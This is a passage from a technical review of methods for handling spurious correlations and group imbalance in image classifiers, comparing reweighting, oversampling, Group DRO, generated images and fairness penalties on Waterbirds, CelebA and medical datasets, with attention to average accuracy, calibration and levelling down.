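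- *Temperature scaling.* This standard correction divides all of a trained model's scores by one constant, fitted on held-out images. Bouniot and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that Mixup can make calibration worse once this correction is in place. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, describe a case that favours Mixup: when classes overlap, temperature scaling works less well. In their experiments on images with deliberately wrong labels, Mixup was much better calibrated than ERM.

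None of these tests addresses minority groups directly. A method that lowers confidence on every group will reduce overconfidence on blond men, but it may also make the model underconfident on the groups it already classifies well.

### Generated and edited images

Mixup overlays photographs, producing images unlike any the classifier will see in use. Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, blame this for Mixup's mixed record on calibration. They replace the overlays with images from a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. From one noise pattern, they generate a cat, a dog and various blends of the two. The images share a layout, and each shows a single complete animal, gradually more dog-like across the series.

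The blend of cat and dog requested from the generator was an unreliable label because the animal's appearance does not change in proportion to the request. The method therefore relabels each picture using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, based on where the picture lies between a typical cat and a typical dog. The researchers report better calibration than earlier methods, but they designed the method to improve calibration in general, not for minority groups.

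Other generators described in the same paper come closer to producing images for a minority group. Diff-Mix replaces the object in a photograph with one of another class and keeps the background, which could turn a landbird on land into a waterbird on land. DiffuseMix keeps the object and changes the background. A 2015 study cited by Ortiz Pablo and colleagues suggests that new backgrounds may not be enough by themselves. In that study, which was about recognising the same person in different pictures, replacing backgrounds helped only when combined with crops and mirror images.

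Generated images can also introduce a new shortcut. Bringing every Waterbirds group up to 3,498 images would take 3,442 generated waterbirds on land, or 98% of that group, but no generated landbirds on land. If the generator leaves any trace that a network can detect, such as an unusual texture, that trace would always indicate a waterbird in images with land backgrounds, and it would be missing from real photographs.

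When generated images are added to fill out the smaller groups, a classifier can learn to use traces of the generator to predict the class. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer identified this problem in *From Fake to Real* (2023). They train first on generated images alone, with all groups equal in size, and then on real ones. Because every image in the first stage is generated, traces of the generator do not help predict the class. They report higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods on three datasets. The second stage still uses the skewed real data, so it may need reweighting or another correction.

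Matching the 71,629 non-blond women in CelebA would take 70,242 generated pictures of blond men, about 51 for each of the 1,387 real ones. If the generator learned what blond men look like from those 1,387 photographs, its pictures might add little variety. Even if the pictures were perfectly realistic, bringing all four groups up to that size would shift predicted probabilities towards "blond", just as inverse-frequency weights do.

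## What happens to overall accuracy

Rebalancing usually makes a classifier better on minority groups and slightly worse on majority groups. Its effect on average accuracy is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the group's share $s_g$ of the test images:

$$\Delta\text{average}=\sum_g s_g\,\Delta\text{acc}_g$$

Reweighting and oversampling slightly lower accuracy on majority groups and greatly raise it on minority groups. Overall accuracy falls when the spurious correlation in the training data also holds in the test data, because most test images then belong to majority groups, and rises when it no longer holds.

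### Why the test set decides the direction

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds three times, changing only how often each image was drawn. The first run used ERM, the second balanced the sampling across groups that Kumar had guessed without attribute labels, and the third used group-balanced sampling. To guess the groups, Kumar blurred each training image and checked whether the ERM model's prediction changed, which happened for 70% of the minority images and 6% of the majority images. The last row of the table gives the average of the same group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training set.

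| | ERM | Guessed groups balanced | True groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |
| Average, test proportions | 85.8% | 88.9% | 92.3% |
| Average, training proportions | 97.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% |

Balancing the true groups raises average accuracy by 6.5 points on the test set, where 50% of the birds in each class are on the mismatched background, and lowers it by 1.7 points on data like the training set, where 5% are. Average accuracy would stay the same if the share were about 14%, but this is a rough figure because the results come from single runs.

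The losses on majority groups come from birds that are hard to identify. When a bird's shape and plumage fit both classes equally well, guessing from the background is right for 95% of such birds in the training data but only half of them in the test set. Ignoring the background therefore lowers average accuracy on these birds in the training data but not in the test set.

Two studies appear to disagree about how Group DRO affects average accuracy on Waterbirds, mostly because they compute the average differently. Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data and found that Group DRO lowered the average from 97.3% with ordinary ERM to 96.6% with a strong penalty on large parameters, and to 93.2% after a single pass through the training data. Yang and colleagues counted all test images equally and found that Group DRO raised the average from 84.1% to 88.8%.

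Part of the loss in the 2019 figures also comes from the short training that Group DRO needs. When stopped after one pass over the training data, ERM averaged 93.8% on Waterbirds, so early stopping accounts for 3.5 points of the fall and Group DRO for only 0.6. On CelebA, Group DRO accounts for most of the fall. Early stopping lowered ERM's average accuracy from 94.8% to 94.6%, and Group DRO lowered it further to 91.8%.

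The formula accounts for changes in the mix of groups, but not for changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested models on a version of Waterbirds with different bird species in the minority group. Worst-group accuracy fell notably for most existing methods. Group weights prepare a model for a larger share of waterbirds on land, but not for unfamiliar kinds of waterbirds there.

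### When dropping a shortcut hurts without a correlation

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that a model can lose accuracy by ignoring a feature, even if that feature carries no extra information. Their setting is linear regression with more features than training examples, where training picks the smallest parameters that fit the data.

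Suppose the target is $y=2z_1+2z_2$ and the spurious feature is $s=z_1+\alpha z_2$, so $s$ adds nothing to what $z_1$ and $z_2$ already contain. The only training example has $z_1=1$, $z_2=0$, and therefore $s=1$ and $y=2$. A model without $s$ learns

$$\hat{y}=2z_1$$

and ignores $z_2$, which it has never seen vary. A model with $s$ can fit the example with smaller parameters by splitting the weight:

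$$\hat{y}=z_1+s=2z_1+\alpha z_2$$

The true coefficient of $z_2$ is 2. If $\alpha=1.5$, the spurious feature brings the model close to this value, so removing the feature raises the error. If $\alpha=-1$, removing it lowers the error. The effect of removal depends on the directions in which the test data vary but the training data do not, so it can differ between groups. Khani and Liang also prove that removal is not guaranteed to lower the error even when $s$ and $y$ are made independent in both the training and test data.

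In the CelebA experiment, a network predicted whether a person was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing that feature lowered average accuracy and affected the groups very unequally. When hair colour was removed instead, the network depended more on earrings. Further training on unlabelled images restored average accuracy to about its original level without the dependence on earrings. These experiments delete a feature from the model's input, whereas reweighting only discourages its use, so the theory shows that a loss of accuracy is possible but gives no estimate of the loss from reweighting.

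*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that label errors can change how models' accuracy on data like the training data relates to their accuracy where the spurious correlation is weaker. On coloured handwritten digits with few label errors, the two rose together. With many errors, the models that did better on familiar data did worse on the shifted data. On satellite images, this reversal disappeared when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

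### How the benchmark worked

The widest comparison is still the 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, who trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets (six of photographs, three of chest X-rays, two of general text and one of clinical notes). For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and repeated the best one with three random seeds. Nearly all the image models started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

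They distinguish four ways in which the training data can differ from the test data. Three are skews in the training data that are absent from the test data: spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance. In the fourth, attribute generalisation, some attribute values appear only in the test data.

These definitions assume a balanced test set, but CelebA's is unbalanced, with 13% of the people in it blond, close to the 15% in training. Real datasets also combine several problems, so the researchers classified each dataset by its dominant type of problem.

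The researchers ran the comparison with attribute labels for training and validation images, for validation images only, and for neither. Without training labels, the methods that balance groups balance classes instead. When both sets had labels, the researchers selected models by worst-group accuracy on the test set. This probably exaggerates how much average accuracy falls, because it favours settings that raise worst-group accuracy even if they lower the average.

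### Average and worst-group accuracy with group labels

Each cell gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in percent, with group labels known.

| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Oversampling | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.1 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 86.9 | 89.4 / 77.7 | 88.8 / 78.6 | 92.3 / 91.0 |
| CelebA | 95.1 / 62.6 | 91.9 / 89.7 | 92.0 / 87.4 | 91.4 / 89.0 | 91.9 / 90.4 |
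| MetaShift | 91.3 / 82.6 | 91.7 / 85.6 | 91.2 / 85.6 | 91.0 / 85.6 | 88.4 / 85.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 78.2 / 68.9 | 78.2 / 71.6 | 78.1 / 71.9 | 76.9 / 74.4 | 78.0 / 68.9 |
| NICO++ | 84.5 / 37.6 | 85.7 / 41.9 | 84.8 / 40.0 | 83.2 / 37.8 | 75.6 / 23.7 |
| ImageNetBG | 88.4 / 81.0 | 88.4 / 81.0 | 88.5 / 81.0 | 87.3 / 78.2 | 87.2 / 78.5 |

All four corrections raise average accuracy by 5 to 8 points on Waterbirds and lower it by 3 to 4 points on CelebA, where they raise worst-group accuracy by 25 to 28 points. Adjusted accuracy, which counts every group equally, rises on both datasets. Reweighting raises it from 83.1% to 90.7% on Waterbirds and from 86.9% to 92.6% on CelebA. Average accuracy therefore moves in opposite directions on the two datasets because of the group proportions in their test sets.

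Raising worst-group accuracy does not always lower average accuracy. On MetaShift, where the classes are nearly equal in size, reweighting and oversampling raised worst-group accuracy by 3 points and kept the average within half a point of ERM's. On MultiNLI, a text dataset, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.8% to 76.0% while the average stayed at about 81%. On CivilComments, another text dataset, the results were more like those on CelebA, with reweighting raising worst-group accuracy by 9 points and lowering the average by 3.

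Last-layer retraining is the best method on Waterbirds and by far the worst on NICO++. The benchmark retrains the last layer on validation images, and NICO++ has only 25 for each combination of class and setting. That is probably too few to separate 60 classes.

### The claimed trade-off with precision

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, reweighting lowered worst-class precision from 76.4% to 63.2% on CelebA but raised it from 60.7% to 77.5% on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds result contradicts their general conclusion that worst-group accuracy has an "intrinsic tradeoff" with worst-class precision. They also conclude that worst-group accuracy has this tradeoff with ECE.

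The published accuracies imply approximately the following counts for the rarer class, blond people on CelebA and waterbirds on Waterbirds.

| | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, reweighting | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified | 2,420 of 2,660 | 2,510 of 2,660 | 1,040 of 1,284 | 1,140 of 1,284 |
| False alarms | 740 of 17,302 | 1,470 of 17,302 | 680 of 4,510 | 330 of 4,510 |
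| Worst-class precision | 76.4% | 63.2% | 60.7% | 77.5% |

On CelebA, the reweighted model correctly labels about 90 more blond people, at least 49 of them men, but wrongly labels about 730 more people as blond. These false positives explain the loss in both average accuracy and precision. Inverse-frequency weights make the model more likely to predict "blond" when the hair colour is unclear, and most people in CelebA are not blond. If the two classes were equal in size and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall by only about 4 points, from 95.5% to 91.7%.

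The weights push the model towards the rarer class on Waterbirds too. But half of the landbirds in that test set are on water, where the ERM model often mistakes them for waterbirds, and removing these errors has a larger effect. On MetaShift, reweighting left precision almost unchanged (90.6% and 90.2%).

The trade-off is real when the class of interest is rare and the test data are as skewed as the training data, as is often the case in medical screening. Yang and colleagues rightly warn that a classifier with high worst-group accuracy can still produce many false alarms in this setting.

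### Where rebalancing gains little

Without attribute labels, the methods helped mainly against class imbalance and some spurious correlations. On CelebA, oversampling to balance the classes raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 74.1%, compared with 87.4% when group labels were used. On Waterbirds it made almost no difference (70.0%, against 69.1% for ERM), because balancing the classes doesn't remove the correlation between bird and background.

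MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays with race and gender as attributes, is the benchmark's main image example of attribute imbalance. Without attribute labels, none of the methods beat ERM's worst-group accuracy of 68.6% by more than 0.1 points. With them, Group DRO reached 74.4%, but average accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Some of the failure on this kind of problem therefore comes from missing labels, although test-set selection inflates the labelled result.

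Reweighting and oversampling have more difficulty when attribute values in the test set are missing from training. ImageNetBG, which swaps the backgrounds of its test images, has nine classes of equal size and no attribute labels, so every weight equals one and reweighting gives exactly the ERM results. Living17 also has equal classes, so oversampling should have no effect there either, yet it scored 31.4% and ERM scored 27.7%. The difference is most likely due to luck in the choice of settings, which is a reason for caution about gains of 3 or 4 points elsewhere in the benchmark. NICO++ results are even noisier, because worst-group accuracy is the lowest among several hundred groups, typically with 50 test images each.

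*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) includes a version of Waterbirds whose training set has no birds on mismatched backgrounds, such as waterbirds on land. A method that focuses on the images with the highest loss, without using group labels, had an average accuracy of 90.7% on the usual version and 79.0% on this one. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 73.1% to 58.0%. The method can't give more weight to waterbirds on land when the training set has none.

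### What larger pretraining achieved

Yang and colleagues also varied the images used for pretraining. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of one vision transformer design when group labels are known, for ERM and for last-layer retraining.

| Pretraining data | Waterbirds | NICO++ | CheXpert (X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, 1.2 million labelled images | 51.2 / 80.4 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 40.4 / 70.1 |
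| ImageNet-21K, 14 million labelled images | 69.9 / 87.2 | 48.0 / 18.0 | 47.5 / 69.1 |
| SWAG, 3.6 billion Instagram images with hashtags | 82.7 / 87.5 | 50.0 / 34.0 | 48.7 / 72.5 |
| LAION-2B, 2.3 billion images with captions | 39.6 / 75.5 | 33.3 / 33.3 | 49.2 / 69.1 |

The first three rows support the researchers' conclusion that larger and more varied pretraining data help. On Waterbirds, an ERM model pretrained on SWAG comes within 5 points of last-layer retraining. The gain is much smaller on X-rays, which look nothing like the Instagram pictures in SWAG. On X-rays, retraining the last layer adds about 20 to 30 points regardless of the pretraining.

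The LAION row doesn't fit the conclusion. That network was trained on almost 2,000 times as many images as the one in the first row, but it did worse on Waterbirds. It learned from captions, using CLIP. Captions often mention the surroundings as well as the main object, which may lead a network to encode the background. However, the two networks differ in both training method and data, so we can't identify the cause from this comparison.

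Later results with CLIP models also show that scale alone is not enough. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports results for a large CLIP model that classified Waterbirds images using descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird on land", without further training. Its accuracy was 85.8% on average and 25.4% in the worst group. A smaller CLIP model did better on both measures, at 91.7% and 46.4%. On MetaShift, however, the large model reached 96.7% on average and 93.9% in the worst group.

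Correcting vision-language models such as CLIP works about as well as correcting older models. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) adjusts less than 0.2% of the model's parameters and reports 90.2% average accuracy and 86.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports 92.9% and 88.9% for another CLIP model after reweighted training of its last layer. On CelebA, prompt tuning reaches 88.4% in the worst group and 89.7% on average, which is below the 95.1% average of a plain ERM network from 2023.

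Results on text are also mixed. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* found much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with the newer language model DeBERTa than with BERT. In the 2023 benchmark, RoBERTa did no better than BERT on CivilComments under ERM, although it had been trained on far more text.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

On CelebA, newer methods have mostly improved worst-group accuracy without recovering the lost average accuracy. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) penalise a network for relying on features that vary with the attribute within a class. They report average accuracy of 92.7% and worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on CelebA, and 92.1% and 91.2% on Waterbirds. Two other recent methods in their comparison also average between 92% and 93% on both datasets.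 The comparison in *SAGE* shows a somewhat smaller drop in average accuracy for Group DRO on CelebA, with an average of 93.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 88.9%.

Park and colleagues also found that the gain can be large when a shortcut is misleading. On coloured digits, ERM averaged 38.2% accuracy, while oversampling and Group DRO both averaged about 74%. ERM did worse than guessing on this two-class task, which suggests that colour usually indicated the wrong class in the test set.

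All of these results depend on at least dozens of minority images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, published in April 2026, tested smaller minority groups. Apart from one small medical dataset, each training set had 800 images, with eight in each minority group, and each validation set had two per minority group. The "symmetric" versions of the datasets have a minority group in both classes, and the "asymmetric" versions have one in only one class. The networks were small and not pretrained.

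The researchers first trained the classifiers by ERM and then applied each correction to the finished model. One correction, counterfactual knowledge distillation, edits images until the classifier changes its prediction. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

Each cell gives adjusted accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

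| Task (shortcut) | ERM | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square's brightness, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Square's brightness, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling (watermark), symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
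| Blond hair (gender), symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Cancer in tissue (hospital), symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Cancer in tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicle maturity (follicle size) | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

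Group DRO raised adjusted accuracy on all nine tasks, by 6.6 points on average. Last-layer retraining raised it on eight, by 4.2 points on average. On the squares, smiling and cancer tasks, the test groups are equal in size, so adjusted accuracy is the same as overall accuracy. The test sets for blond hair and follicles are skewed like the training data, and the study reports overall accuracy on them only before correction, so it is unknown whether the corrections lowered it, as they do on the full CelebA.

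Rebalancing barely helped on blond hair. The worst group in that test set has 165 images, and Group DRO classified only two more of them correctly on the symmetric version. Eight training photographs are probably too few for a small network to learn what a minority group looks like, however heavily they are weighted. Last-layer retraining had the further disadvantage of reusing training images that the network had already fitted. This method did best on the follicles, where the smallest group had 93 training images.

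Counterfactual distillation gained 19 points on average, but it had more information because its teacher, a network standing in for a human expert, was trained on data without the spurious correlation. The study did not test fixed weights or oversampling.

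## What happens to bias scores, and which group pays

A gap between two groups can close because the worse-off group improves or because the better-off group declines. Suppose a classifier screens two groups of patients for a disease, and 1,000 people in each group have it. The classifier finds 90% of the cases in group A and 70% in group B. The table compares this classifier with four corrected versions.

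| Classifier | Cases found in A | Cases found in B | Gap | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 400 |
| Only B improves | 90% | 82% | 8 points | 280 |
| B improves, A declines | 86% | 78% | 8 points | 360 |
| Only A declines | 78% | 70% | 8 points | 520 |
| Both decline | 70% | 62% | 8 points | 680 |

All four corrections have the same bias score, although the last one misses more than twice as many cases as the first. Philosophers and lawyers speak of levelling down when a gap closes at the better-off group's expense. To detect it, one can calculate how much of the narrowing comes from the better-off group's decline:

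$$\text{share}=\frac{r_A^{\text{before}}-r_A^{\text{after}}}{\text{gap}^{\text{before}}-\text{gap}^{\text{after}}}$$

Here $r_A$ is the better-off group's rate. The share is 0%, 33%, 100% and 167% for the four corrections. It exceeds 100% when both groups' rates fall, because the better-off group's rate then falls by more than the gap narrows.

In Kumar's Waterbirds runs, balancing the true groups narrowed the accuracy gap between landbirds on land and waterbirds on land from 42.4 to 11.0 points. Only 9% of that narrowing came from lower accuracy on the landbirds. In other data, the decline in the more accurate group accounts for a much larger share.

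### A simulation on tabular data

Ionescu and colleagues tested Kamiran–Calders weights on simulated tabular data, using 3,000 datasets of 10,000 records for each of six set-ups. In every set-up, 10% of group B had the event to be predicted, such as a disease. The rate in group A was 7%, 10% or 13.5%, and group A made up either a fifth or half of the records. All the labels were correct.

The weights did the most harm when group A was a minority with the higher rate. Without weights, a logistic regression missed 30.7% of the minority's cases and about 41% of the majority's, so the minority was better off. With weights, it missed 36.8% and about 39%. The gap shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, and 74% of the narrowing came from missing more of the minority's cases. That share was 42% when the groups were equal in size and 15% when the group with the higher rate was the majority.

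Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. Among 10,000 people, 2,000 of them in the minority, the weighted model misses about 16 more cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority. These changes nearly cancel in the total, but the minority is a quarter of the majority's size, so the average risk of a missed case rises almost four times as much for minority members as it falls for majority members.

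The reason lies in how the weights move the predictions. For a logistic regression that knows each person's group, they shift the log-odds of the event by

$$\text{shift}_g=\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)}-\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid g)}{1-P(Y=1\mid g)}$$

This moves each group's rate towards the overall rate, here 10.7%, which is always closer to the larger group's rate. The minority's log-odds fall by 0.26, while the majority's rise by only 0.08. A minority patient's predicted risk of 55% drops to 49%, so a model with a 50% threshold now misses that case.

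The pattern held for all six classifiers tested, from logistic regression to a small neural network, and the minority's miss rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points. The decision tree had almost no gap in this set-up before weighting, and the weights created a gap of 4.3 points.

The same arithmetic applies to images if the network can recognise the group and the weights keep their effect. On CelebA, Kamiran–Calders weights multiply a woman's odds of "blond" by 0.55 and a man's by 8.4. A woman's predicted probability of being blond would drop from 60% to 45%, for example, so the model should miss more blond women as it finds more blond men. No experiment described here has measured this on CelebA with these weights.

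The 74% figure does not apply to image classifiers. In the simulation, group membership was a column in the table, but a network has to infer it from pixels and may do so badly. The weights can also have almost no effect on a network trained for long enough. The simulated difference between the groups was real and persisted in the test data. In Waterbirds, the link between bird and background disappears in the test set, so a classifier that stops relying on it makes fewer errors. Most image studies also use inverse-frequency weights, which raise the odds of a rare class in every group. These weights should reduce missed cases in both groups and add false alarms instead, as reweighting did on CelebA.

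### Levelling down on CelebA

The closest image evidence is *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), in which Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues applied published fairness methods to CelebA. The table gives averages over 13 attributes, such as smiling and black hair. The groups are the two sexes, so each contains people with and without the attribute. Some methods used one network for all attributes and others used a separate network for each, and each type has its own baseline.

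| Method | True-positive rate, better-off sex | True-positive rate, worse-off sex | Gap | Accuracy, worse-off sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, one network for all attributes | 72.3% | 57.1% | 15.2 | 89.5% |
| Reweighting | 67.4% | 59.7% | 7.7 | 89.1% |
| Domain-independent training | 75.6% | 66.1% | 9.6 | 88.9% |
| ERM, one network per attribute | 73.9% | 61.3% | 12.5 | 90.1% |
| Penalty on the true-positive gap | 56.1% | 52.3% | 3.8 | 87.9% |
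| Generated images for the weaker sex | 74.1% | 59.8% | 14.3 | 90.4% |

Reweighting halved the true-positive gap, but 65% of the narrowing came from a lower true-positive rate for the better-off sex. The rate for the worse-off sex rose by 2.7 points, while accuracy fell slightly for both sexes. Penalizing the gap produced the best bias score in the table by lowering the true-positive rate by 18 points for one sex and 9 for the other. Only the generated images raised accuracy for the worse-off sex, by 0.2 points, and they left a larger gap than the other alternatives to ERM.

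Zietlow and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks' capacity. A network that classifies every training image correctly has no error gap between groups on the training set, so a penalty computed on that set has no gap to reduce. The gap appears on new images because the network generalises better to some groups than to others. A method can still narrow this gap by making the network worse overall, since a model that guesses at random has the same error rate for every group.

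The conclusion that fairness methods make every group worse depends on how the groups are defined. Zietlow and colleagues split CelebA into four groups by sex and class, and generated extra images for whichever group was doing worst. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while average accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Reweighting and Group DRO produce similar but larger gains for blond men. Men as a whole include many dark-haired men whom the network already classifies well, and losses among them can outweigh gains among the few blond men.

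Levelling down can also satisfy a fairness rule with the least loss of accuracy. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) point out that changing a model's least confident predictions reduces accuracy only slightly. To equalise the share of cases found while losing as little accuracy as possible, a developer would change uncertain predictions in both groups, from negative to positive in the worse-off group and from positive to negative in the better-off one. Raising the worse-off group to the better-off group's level would require changing predictions that are more likely to be right. Their demonstrations use tabular data. In one, on German credit records, reweighting with a popular software toolkit raised the results for women and lowered them for men. Russell is an author of both papers, so the two are not independent.

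*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* gives a starker case, in which performance fell by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points in the worst-off subgroup after decision thresholds were adjusted to equalise error rates. This would appear as an improvement in the audit because the worst-off subgroup lost less than the others.

### Benchmarks on medical and social attributes

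In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) tested whether any method reliably beats ERM on medical images. They trained more than 7,000 models using eleven algorithms and ten datasets of X-rays, skin photographs, eye images and other scans, and grouped patients by age, sex, race or skin type. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. No method was significantly better than ERM in overall AUC, in AUC for the worst group or in the gap between groups. This also held on data from other hospitals or scanners.

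The methods may still have had an effect. The significance test compared their ranks across datasets, so a method that helped with one kind of bias but failed with another would not pass. Some of the datasets were also small, with only 110 brain scans in the smallest. Choosing among ERM models by their worst-group AUC instead of their overall AUC was a simpler intervention that did pass the test, improving performance for the worst group without a significant overall loss.

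AUC can also miss changes that matter to patients, because it does not depend on the decision threshold. Two groups can have the same AUC while the model, at one shared threshold, overdiagnoses one group and underdiagnoses the other. In *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) therefore measured differences in true-positive and false-positive rates at a fixed threshold. On chest X-rays, Group DRO reduced their disparity score from about 0.25 to 0.16 and lowered AUC by 0.008. Their own method reduced the disparity score to 0.13. However, both of their fairness measures are ratios between the worst and best groups, so neither shows which group became worse off.

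A newer benchmark, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026), reports that. It compares each corrected model with a carefully tuned ERM model on seven image datasets and records whether accuracy, or AUC on the two medical datasets, rose or fell in each of the two groups. The table shows the number of datasets with each outcome.

| Method | Both groups gain | Only the worse-off gains | Both lose | Only the better-off gains |
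|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment (random image distortions) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixup | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Balanced resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bias Mimicking | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Last-layer retraining | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Penalty on the gap | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Group DRO narrowed the accuracy gap between groups on five of the seven datasets, but it also lowered accuracy for both groups on five. RandAugment widened the gap on five datasets but raised accuracy for both groups on all seven. Anyone choosing by the gap alone would prefer Group DRO. The paper's summary reports consistent gains in parity from augmentation, a claim that better fits the number of groups that improved than the change in the gaps.

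Most of these changes are small. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise wavy hair, Group DRO lowered accuracy for the worse-off sex by 0.3 points and RandAugment raised it by 0.1. The counts show the direction of the changes but little about their size. They can also differ between validation and test images. Last-layer retraining helped both groups on all seven datasets in validation but on only two in testing, probably because it fits the last layer to the validation images.

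Resampling can improve one bias score while worsening another. On Waterbirds, it widened the accuracy gap between water and land backgrounds from 2.9 to 5.0 points, but raised a score for equal error rates from 66.5 to 90.9, where 100 is best. The ERM model misclassifies landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and these errors partly balance when accuracy is computed for each background, which narrows the gap. Tan and colleagues also caution against using Waterbirds to judge fairness methods, since many that succeed there fail on datasets with social groups.

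### Bias amplification after balancing

Balancing the labels does not necessarily stop a model from learning a stereotype. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-50 to recognise objects in COCO and activities in imSitu, a set of photographs labelled with verbs such as "cooking". They then removed images until men and women appeared equally often with each label.

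Amplification is the difference between how well a second network, trained on the first model's outputs, can guess a person's gender and how well gender can be guessed from the true labels. Before the comparison, enough random errors are added to the true labels to make them as inaccurate as the model.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
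| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Gender guessed from labels with added errors | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Gender guessed from the model's outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification | 9.9 points | 10.4 points | 20.5 points | 21.6 points |
| Mean average precision | 58.2% | 48.2% | 41.0% | 34.6% |

After balancing, gender could be predicted from the labels barely better than by guessing, which is right half the time, but it could still be predicted from the models' outputs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that unlabelled objects explain this, like the hairnets in the example by Tokas and colleagues. For example, children may often appear in cooking scenes, and may appear more often with women than with men across the dataset. A model that associates children with cooking will then predict cooking too often for women.

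After balancing, the model's outputs revealed less about gender, by 7 points on COCO, but amplification stayed the same because the comparison value fell by about as much. Part of the amplification may come from how it was measured, because the second network saw the model's detailed scores in one case and only yes-or-no labels in the other, and scores can carry more information. Balancing also removed 73% of the COCO images, which made the model much less accurate.

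Oversampling would avoid discarding images, but it would leave the children in the cooking scenes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues instead trained the model to make gender harder for an opponent network to predict. This adversarial training cut amplification by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points. On CIFAR-10S, adversarial training lowered accuracy and worsened the bias score.

### Which groups to balance

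Balancing a dataset by sex may not close a performance gap between men and women if an unlabelled object causes the gap. In one case, a chest X-ray model diagnosed one sex better than the other, and balancing the data by sex did not help. Researchers later found that the model used chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these were distributed differently among men and women. Once the test images were balanced for drains and wires, the model did equally well for both sexes.

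Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, built this situation into four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, CelebA and online comments. In the X-ray version, the class is fluid around the lungs, the spurious attribute is a pacemaker and the second attribute is sex. The pacemaker predicts the class for 95% of the training images of one sex and 80% of those of the other, but for half of the test images. They then applied resampling and Group DRO, defining the groups in different ways. The table gives test results for the second attribute, averaged over the two methods.

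| Groups used for balancing | Accuracy, worse-off value | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
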